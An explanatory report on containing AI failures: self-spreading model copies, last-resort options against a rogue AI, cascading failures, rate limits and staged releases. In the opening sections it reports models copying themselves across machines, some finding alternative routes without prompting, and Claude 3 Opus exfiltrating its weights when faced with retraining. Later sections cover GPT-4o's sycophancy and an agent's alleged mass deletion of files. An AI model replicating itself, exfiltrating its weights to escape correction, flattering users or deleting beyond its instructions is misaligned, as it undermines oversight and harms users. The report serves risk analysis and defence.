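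Copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single instruction in Canada and spread without human help to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. In a larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate, excluding refusals, was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

Suppose one copy starts spreading and each copy makes one attempt an hour. At a 6% success rate, the number of copies doubles about every 12 hours, so a team that can remove 100 copies a day has about three days before new copies appear faster than it can remove them. At 33%, the number doubles every 2.4 hours and the team has about nine hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion.

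Real spread would be slower, because the test machines had simple flaws and none of the usual defences, and the instructions named the target. Outside a laboratory, a model would have to find computers that are both poorly defended and powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test that step.

The experiment also measured what models can do when told to, not what they do unprompted. In other experiments, models have tried to copy themselves, usually in response to a particular situation. After researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. For now, trouble seems more likely to come from a person who deliberately releases such a program than from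 a model that starts copying itself unprompted, but responders would face the same deadline in both cases.

### If copies have already spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, assesses three last resorts against an AI system that threatens humanity or the survival of the government. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

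One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, so it might disable the power grid, which people need to fight back, but leave data centres working. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

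Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI system to spread and coordinate, but it would not remove any of them. The internet has no central switch, and it has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is more feasible, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But stored copies of the directory would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Meanwhile, the people trying to remove the system would have lost their own communications.

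Governments could also release other AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would find and delete it. The defenders could run their programs on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its resources. But a program independent enough to defeat the rogue system might be impossible to control. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative.

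He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should plan with partners in advance and focus on prevention. His study assesses the options that remain after early containment has failed. It deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which could be enough while there are few copies.

Veitch and Clout accept harm to other species during an eradication campaign if the eradication succeeds and those species can recover quickly. During the removal of possums from New Zealand's Kapiti Island, traps killed 181 birds, 39% of them kererū, a native pigeon. After the possums and then the rats had gone, kererū numbers rose up to sixfold. A worldwide internet shutdown would probably meet neither of Veitch and Clout's conditions.

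Deciding would also take time, and the copies would continue to multiply while officials investigated. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played a National Security Council committee advising the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One key need was to establish who was responsible for the attack.

### How far the comparison holds

Vermeer also makes the comparison with invasive species, though mainly to explain his digital vermin. He likens using them to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that the rogue AI system is coming to dominate. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* draws broader warnings from evolutionary biology. The relation between growth and removal carries over from weeds to software, but the weed data can't supply a growth rate for software, and an infested hectare has no exact equivalent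 on a network.

Software is in some ways easier to remove than a weed. A crew has to kill each plant, but one security update can protect every computer that installs it. Copies of the same model also share the same weaknesses. However, Air and colleagues found that the copies in their tests differed in how they had arrived and were set up, so a search for one pattern would miss some of them. A fix is more useful if it closes the flaw that lets all of them in.

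Responders' second advantage is that the models need powerful hardware, though this advantage is shrinking. The larger Qwen model needs two data-centre chips that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, so responders can rule out most computers and know where to look first. But Qwen3.6-27B runs on one older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, and a model of its size can fit on a top consumer graphics card. Large file transfers and busy chips are also weak warning signs, because they are normal at any company that works with AI.

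Most weeds spread first to nearby ground, where a crew can draw a boundary and search inside it. Distance would narrow a search for copied software much less. The four machines in Palisade's chain were on three continents, so even a few copies may leave responders with a very large area to search.

Copies may also hide on purpose and change their approach within minutes, whereas a weed adapts over generations. In some of Palisade's runs, the model downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the machine it was on, without anyone suggesting it. Blocking one route may therefore only lead the copies to use another.

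California could declare a weed eradicated after three years without finding a plant because its crews could walk the ground. Nobody can search every disconnected disk for a file, and a file doesn't lose its ability to spread with age, as seed eventually does. Even after a successful removal, people would have to monitor permanently for new copies and keep a response team trained to deal with them.

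## Failures that cascade, and what financial crises show about limits

A failure can also spread without being copied. If a supplier's AI agent sends a customer's agent the wrong delivery date, the customer's agent may cancel a warehouse shift, and the warehouse may then turn away a lorry full of food. Only the supplier's agent made a mistake, but the harm grew because the customer's agent and the warehouse each acted sensibly on what they received from the one before.

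Economists have studied such cascades among banks for decades, and regulators have reconstructed two failures in automated markets almost minute by minute. This work shows how one failure leads to many and how limits on speed or spending can help contain them.

### How one bank's failure spreads

A failing bank can pass its losses to the firms that lent it money. It can also harm firms it has never dealt with, because a hurried sale of its assets lowers the price of similar assets they hold. And banks that rely on the same model can make the same mistake at the same time, even if they have no dealings with each other.

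Suppose four banks, A, B, C and D, each have this balance sheet, in millions of dollars:

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to households and firms | 42 | Deposits | 75 |
| Bonds | 40 | Loans from the other banks | 18 |
| Loans to the other banks | 18 | Capital (the owners' stake) | 7 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital of 7. For simplicity, we assume a failed bank repays nothing to the others. Bank A fails because of a fraud, and what happens to the other banks depends on who lent to it. In the paired arrangement, A and B lend only to each other, and so do C and D. In the dense arrangement, every bank lends 6 to each of the other three.

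| | Paired | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | B loses 18 and fails. C and D lose nothing. | B, C and D lose 6 each and survive. |
| A fails, and the sale of its bonds lowers bond prices by 5% | B fails too. C and D lose about 4 each, because B's bonds also go on sale, and survive. | B, C and D lose 8 each and fail. |

The dense arrangement spreads the loss from A's failure thinly enough for the other banks to absorb, but it leaves each of them with capital of only 1. A fall in bond prices that costs each bank 2 would then make them all fail. Banks that behave alike can also fail together without any links between them. If all four banks had made bad loans because they relied on the same credit model, and each had lost 8, they would all have failed under either arrangement.

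Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, found a similar "robust-yet-fragile" pattern in a mathematical model that allows for networks of any structure. More links make a widespread collapse less likely, but if one happens, it can spread extremely far. Dense links therefore tend to absorb small shocks but spread large ones. They suggest this is why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to what followed.

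Even when shocks are small, adding links can increase the risk of contagion. Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson (2021), in *Solvency distress contagion risk*, found that as a banking network becomes more connected and more regular, this risk first rises and then falls. They found that sparse, uneven networks, like those between real banks, are particularly prone to contagion.

### The same channels in AI systems

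Agents that act on each other's output are the closest equivalent of banks that lend to each other, but errors spread differently from debts. Bank A's lenders can together lose at most the 18 they lent it, however many of them there are. An agent that gives a wrong price to other agents passes the whole error to each of them, whether there are three or 300. More links dilute an error only if the agents that receive it also compare it with other sources.

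Those sources must also fail independently. Suppose an agent asks three other agents a yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer, and each of the three is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three run on the same model and always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes the answer look better supported than it is.

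When many firms rely on one model, problems can spread between firms that have no dealings with each other, as they do in a forced sale. A faulty update can reach every customer at once. If the provider's service stops, its customers may all switch to the same rival, which then slows down for its existing customers too. A company that names a substitute provider should therefore ask how many other companies have named the same one.

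Financial regulators share this worry. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, examined firms' dependence on a few critical AI suppliers, including how easily they could replace one. The board said national authorities were at an "early stage" in tracking such risks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). It listed supplier dependence and market correlation among the hardest risks to monitor, partly because there is little data.

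In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI (FinTech Global, *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*, 2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of frontier models, especially for cybersecurity. According to the FSB's summary of the letter (2026), he called for safe model releases, robust ways for firms to respond and recover, and resilience among critical suppliers. He also warned that optimism about AI, together with high share prices and borrowing, could make a future market fall worse, a danger that would exist even if every model worked perfectly.

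### How often different models make the same mistake

A firm that uses models from several companies can still face shared failures, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

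They also simulated a job market in which firms hire for the same kind of job and each interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model with identical rankings, 75% would have got none. Using different models therefore helped, but far less than independent judgement would have.

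Copies of one model add very little to each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents bet on the answers to questions. The *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* experiments gave an average correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents that shared a model. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

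**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)**

which here gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent on its own.

Voting between different models can also be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Weak voters can make a majority less accurate even when errors are independent, but in this test the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

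Checking models in pairs can also understate the risk that they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that matched how often pairs failed together predicted half as many shared misses. Because 17 is a small count, the plausible range is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction.

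Some of this agreement may arise simply because some questions are hard, just as two students can both miss the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a hard question. When they examined only OpenAI's models, they saw hardly any correlation, but a correlation appeared once they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether the agreement came from hard questions or shared blind spots.

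The dispute matters to a company that hopes a different model would do better on the same cases. It matters less to one that already relies on a second model as a check, because the check fails whenever both models are wrong, whatever the reason.

Results also vary by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though some answers may have leaked into the models' training data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 questions, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with each other. A company that wants one model to check another should run both on its own past cases and count how often both are wrong, because brand names don't show whether two models are independent.

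### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, reconstructs the sequence. The collapse began with futures on the S&P 500 share index, contracts whose value follows the share prices of 500 large companies.

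| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, begin to sell contracts they have just bought. The price falls about 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | These traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, but between them add only about 200 to what they hold |
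| 14:45:28 | An automatic rule at the futures exchange stops trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the futures price soon begins to recover |
| 14:40 to 15:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier |
| 15:00 | Most prices are back near their earlier level |

The selling program limited its speed by aiming to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours. A limit will loosen just when people need it if it is tied to a quantity that the failure itself increases.

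*The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures exchange's trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. A test of their programs on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong. The cause remains disputed. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders in the same market that day, and he pleaded guilty to manipulation.

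Futures recovered just after the five-second pause, which suggests that the pause helped, although one episode can't prove it. It did not protect individual shares, many of which reached their most extreme prices afterwards. In June 2010 the securities regulator, the SEC, approved rules requiring every exchange to pause trading in an S&P 500 share if its price moved 10% in five minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

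Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had no such pause in its own systems. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new trading code over several days in July 2012, but a technician missed one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The old function no longer received the count it needed to detect when an order was complete, so once it started, it kept trading.

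| 1 August 2012, New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:01 | Knight's systems begin sending staff automatic emails that mention the old function. They send 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 09:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending unwanted orders. Senior staff see large holdings building up |
| 09:30 to about 10:15 | Engineers look for the cause while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which turns on the old function there too |
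| About 10:15 | The orders stop, after 4 million trades made in response to 212 customer orders |

Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not want to sell. Knight Capital Group (2012) announced the next day that it had traded out of the whole position at a loss of about $440 million. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the failure.

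One account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted holdings would have passed $2 million in about one second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had responded by preventing that particular error from recurring. An automatic spending limit would have been a better response, because it works even when nobody has foreseen the cause of a loss.

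### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

Stock exchanges have rules that let them cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, restoring what each side held before. After the Flash Crash they cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those before the fall and let the rest stand, so someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price did not get their shares back. The SEC (2010) criticised the process as unclear because the exchanges had chosen the 60% line after the event. One exchange said that the time they took to agree on a percentage had also delayed the announcement.

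New rules set most of the thresholds in advance:

| Situation | Trades that the exchanges cancel |
|---|---|
| A pause has halted a single stock | Those at least 3%, 5% or 10% away from the price that triggered the pause, with the wider limits for cheaper shares |
| An event affects 5 to 19 stocks, with no pause | Those at least 10% away from the reference price |
| An event affects 20 or more stocks, with no pause | Those at least 30% away from the reference price |

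When Knight's system failed two years later, the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, as City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. The exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at or above $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's list of cut-offs. Knight had to honour its remaining trades. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said the new pauses and clear cancellation rules had helped limit the impact, according to a summary of her statement in CMS's *SEC* (2012).

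Cancelling a trade can also harm someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a firm buys shares during a crash and immediately sells futures to protect itself against a further fall. If the exchange cancels only the share purchase, the firm is left with an unintended bet on falling prices. Four of the nine commenters on the new rules wanted exchanges to correct the price and let the trade stand, which is closer to compensation than to restoration. Companies whose agents deal with each other face the same choice, and they will find it easier to agree on a rule before either side has lost money.

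### What a limit guarantees

Knight's loss grew for as long as its engineers were looking for the cause. A rate limit, which caps how much a system may do in a given time, turns the earlier formula for total damage into a ceiling that holds before anyone understands the failure:

**loss ≤ maximum rate × (detection lag + response time)**

Claude Code's alleged deletion of 48,218 files shows how much difference a limit can make. TechRadar reports that the deletions took 103 seconds, or about 468 files a second, but the only evidence is the developer's own account, in a Reddit post since deleted. With a cap of 10 deletions a minute and someone to stop the agent after five minutes, the loss would have been at most 50 files.

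The details of this incident show that such a cap has to count deletions, in the part of the system that carries them out. In the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's retelling, the developer had asked the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, but the test area contained 614 folders that were really links to the live files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, the agent wrote a clean-up script that failed to recognise such links. The script followed them and deleted the originals, along with the saved history that could have restored them. A cap on the agent's commands would have counted the whole script as one command.

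A limit of 10 deletions a minute would also have slowed the intended work. The developer wanted to remove about 7,300 of the files deleted that day, which would have taken more than 12 hours at that rate. Two other kinds of limit would have let this work run at full speed. A spending cap limits the total money spent or actions taken, and a circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold.

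| Limit | Most live files lost | Effect on the intended clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit of 10 deletions a minute, with a person stopping the agent after 5 minutes | 50 | Takes over 12 hours |
| Spending cap of 7,500 deletions for the whole job | 7,500 | None |
| Circuit breaker that counts the live files every second and halts the script once 100 have gone | Under 600 | None, unless it halts by mistake |

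The spending cap allows the largest loss of the three, but it is the only one that works even if nobody is watching and every sensor fails. The circuit breaker works only if someone chose the right thing to measure. A designer can combine them, for example by using a breaker to catch the expected failures early and a cap in case the breaker does not trip.

### Choosing a limit

The same formula, turned round, gives the highest rate a company can safely allow:

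**highest safe rate = loss the company can accept ÷ (detection lag + response time)**

In the earlier refund example, the company could absorb a loss of $12,000. If tests with planted errors show that its staff need up to 40 minutes to notice and stop the agent, the highest safe limit on refunds is $300 a minute. If genuine refunds never exceed $120 a minute, a limit of $150 a minute would leave room for a busy day and cap the loss at $6,000.

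If genuine refunds sometimes reach $500 a minute, no rate limit can both let them all through and keep losses within the company's maximum. The company would have to cut its response time to 24 minutes, accept a larger loss or hold some refunds for checking. Raising the limit until complaints stop is easier, but the company could then no longer guarantee that losses would stay within the maximum.

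The time in the formula should come from the hour of the week when people would take longest to respond. If nobody watches the agent for eight hours overnight, the safe rate falls to $25 a minute. A company could lower the limit at night or set a spending cap that a person has to renew each morning.

### How limits fail

A rate limit cannot prevent the harm from a single irreversible action. An agent that may send only one email a day can still send someone's diagnosis to a stranger, and one large payment can do more harm than a thousand small ones. Limits therefore need to cap the size of each action as well as the number of actions, and the most harmful actions need a check before they happen.

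Splitting work between accounts can also get around a limit. If 200 agents may each delete 10 files a minute, together they may delete 2,000 a minute. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because an agent that hands parts of a job to helpers splits the work automatically. The US rule that Knight broke requires brokers to apply financial limits to the combined orders of each customer and of the broker itself. An AI operator can likewise limit its agents' combined actions by counting them at the database or bank account the agents share.

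A limit may also block the repair. At 10 files a minute, restoring 48,218 files would take more than three days. Knight had to place many more orders to sell the shares it had bought, so a rule that stopped all its trading would have left it holding them while prices moved. The people who carry out a repair need a separate account that has higher limits and that the agent cannot use. That account still needs a cap, because a hurried repair can go wrong, as it did at Knight.

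### When people can see the halt coming

A circuit breaker can make a market fall worse if investors rush to sell before it trips. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the trading day lasted about half an hour including the pause. The authorities then suspended the rule. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once, and their selling pushed prices towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

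The American experience of March 2020 suggests the opposite. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four separate days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. On three of those days the index ended lower than it had been at the halt, but it never reached the next limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members were judging a system they helped to run. Central banks were also intervening that month, so the halts alone can't explain the calmer market.

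The gap between the first and second limits may explain part of the difference. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, while in the United States a further fall of six points would only trigger another 15-minute pause. Two episodes in very different markets aren't enough evidence to confirm this explanation.

The danger that a limit will cause a rush among AI systems depends on whether anyone gains by acting first. Nobody gains if an agent that tidies files hurries to finish before a limit takes effect. But if a ticket seller is known to stop taking orders when its system is overloaded, each shopper gains by having an agent order immediately, and thousands of these orders together cause the overload. The seller can weaken that incentive by slowing orders gradually as load rises and keeping each buyer's place in the queue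 during a pause.

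## Releasing a system in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a small group first and widens access only if nothing goes wrong, which limits how many people a faulty system can harm. Real users do things that testers don't, so a staged release can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, although the first group bears the risk of those faults on behalf of everyone else.

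### Planning the stages

Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies' sites, requires each team to write a plan before releasing new software. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan must define the measures that show success or failure, the order in which the software will spread and the steps to take if something goes wrong. A new version goes to employees first and then to a growing share of customers, starting with users of the free service. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the old version.

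An AI developer can plan a release in five steps.

1. Choose the first group. It should consist of people who will notice a fault and report it, and whom the developer can compensate if the fault harms them. Employees are the easiest to reach, but they are unlike most customers, so a random sample should follow.
2. Choose the measures to watch. They should include the failures the team fears most as well as whether users are satisfied. Comparing the first group with people still using the old version helps to rule out other causes, such as a busy week.
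3. Set the threshold for stopping before the stage begins. One event is enough for a permanent harm, while ordinary errors need a count.
4. Set a minimum length for each stage, based on the detection lag and the number of uses the team needs to see.
5. Name the person who may halt the release. Someone with that authority should be on duty at all hours and shouldn't need a manager's permission or proof of the cause, since a mistaken halt usually costs only a few days.

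Suppose the clinic's IT supplier serves 400 clinics and wants to update the appointment agent. In the earlier example, the supplier didn't learn of the misdirected test results for ten days, so each stage involving real patients lasts longer than that.

| Stage | Who gets the update | Minimum length | The supplier stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's staff, using invented patients | 3 days | One message goes to the wrong person |
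| 2 | 4 clinics that have agreed to check every outgoing message | 2 weeks | One message goes to the wrong person |
| 3 | 40 clinics picked at random | 2 weeks | One message goes to the wrong person, or wrong cancellations are 50% more common than at clinics with the old version |
| 4 | All 400 clinics | The old version stays ready for 3 months | One message goes to the wrong person, or wrong cancellations rise 50% above their earlier rate |

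### How many uses a stage needs

If a system fails at random in a proportion p of its uses, each use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

**chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

A 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once requires about 3 ÷ p uses, where p is the probability of that failure in a single use. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, that is about 30,000 uses.

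Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million uses a day and a new version fails once in 10,000. A stage that covers 1% of uses will meet about 10 failures a day, while a full release will meet about 1,000. The 1% stage handles 100,000 uses a day, so the time it needs depends on how rare the failure is:

| Failure rate | Uses for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time in a 1% stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes |
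| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 8 years |

These times hold only if somebody recognises every failure. If users report only one failure in 100, a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses is reported once in a million uses, and the stage needs 30 days instead of 7 hours. Better reporting can therefore shorten a stage as much as a larger first group can, without exposing more people. No practical stage is long enough to reveal the rarest failures, so the developer has to prevent any that would be catastrophic by other means.

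One failure is also weak evidence against a new version if the old one sometimes failed too. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and the new one fails twice as often. In a 1% stage with 100,000 uses a day, the team should expect about 10 failures a day from a version as good as the old one and 20 from the worse one. If the team halts the release after any day with 20 or more failures, it will stop a good version on about one day in 290, but it will have only about an even chance of catching the bad one on any given day. Over three days, the expected counts are 30 and 60, and a threshold of 45 would catch the bad version about 98% of the time and stop a good one less than 1% of the time.

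### When a stage is too short

A stage that ends before anyone knows of a fault protects no one outside the first group, because everyone else still receives the faulty version. Suppose the chatbot's fault takes three days to come to light, however many people are using it:

| Release plan | Failures before anyone knows |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 3,000 |
| 1% of uses for one day, then everyone | 2,010 |
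| 1% of uses for four days, then everyone | 30 |

The one-day stage reduces the total only because the full release starts a day later. Similarly, if the clinic's supplier had widened access every week, more clinics would have received the fault three days before the supplier heard about it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users before releasing it, but still missed a serious fault. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

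| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI sees that the model is not behaving as it should, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to bring back the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Its A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

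The training probably explains why the A/B test missed the problem. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used such ratings as one of its measures, and because people often like agreement, a more sycophantic model could score better on it.

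The final rollout was also too short. It took about a day, and OpenAI needed two more days to recognise the fault. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of them to the fault, but only if OpenAI had also watched for sycophancy, so the choice of measures was the more important mistake.

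OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results look good. In some cases, it planned to add a trial phase for volunteers.

### Updates that skipped the stages

The security company CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages when one of its updates crashed millions of Windows devices, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. New versions of its Falcon software went to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike did not use stages to release the small files that specified which signs of attack the software should look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released a faulty file of this kind at 04:09 UTC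 on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair the ones that had crashed. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

The faulty file made the software look for a 21st value when it had only 20. CrowdStrike said it trusted the file partly because four earlier files of the same type had worked. But CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) shows that the earlier files accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read it. Those files could not have revealed the fault, however many machines ran them. The formula for finding a failure counts only uses that could trigger it, so it excludes those runs.

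A staged release would easily have caught this fault, because it crashed machines soon after they loaded the file. Even a few dozen machines would probably have been enough to reveal it. CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group first and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

Cloudflare had the same gap. Its staged process covered new software but not configuration changes, which alter how existing software behaves and could reach the whole network in seconds. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change to a database's permissions. The change doubled the size of a file used by an AI model that tells human visitors from bots. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine in its network, where it exceeded a size limit and caused the software that handles web traffic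 to fail. Errors began at 11:28 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Cloudflare had been changing the database gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. The database produced a new file every five minutes, and whether the file was good depended on which part of the database produced it. The network kept failing and recovering, so engineers suspected an attack. Changing a system gradually offers little protection if its output goes everywhere at once.

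An automated test detected the problem within three minutes, but engineers took about two hours to become confident of the cause. With a staged release, they could have reversed the latest change without understanding why it had failed. Seventeen days later, before Cloudflare had fixed this weakness, another configuration change that was applied instantly interrupted service to 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes.

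Both companies had reason to send these updates quickly, since attackers change their methods and a slow defence leaves customers exposed. But stages can be short when faults show up quickly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announces that most configuration changes now spread gradually, with automatic checks and reversal, and that machines that cannot read a new file keep the last good one where possible. One Cloudflare system that already worked in stages started more than 50 releases in a week, so a company can release in stages and still make frequent changes.

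### Restricted access to powerful models

Developers also use stages to limit deliberate misuse. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models lists staged access among its examples of safety mitigations. A developer might start with only vetted users and widen access as monitoring results come in, or initially withhold the model's weights.

An early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, so it first published only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. At each step, OpenAI increased the size of the model rather than the number of people who could use it. Each step was permanent because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Two graduate students published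 their own copy of the largest version in August, before OpenAI released it.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks.

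Finding the flaws was much faster than fixing them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Each serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The number of patches was low partly because many of the reports were recent, and the count may have missed some. Still, if a restricted stage is meant to let defenders fix flaws, its length should depend on how quickly they can fix them.

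In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. When separate AI systems detect a request about hacking or certain other risky subjects, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests affected were harmless. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of these restrictions.

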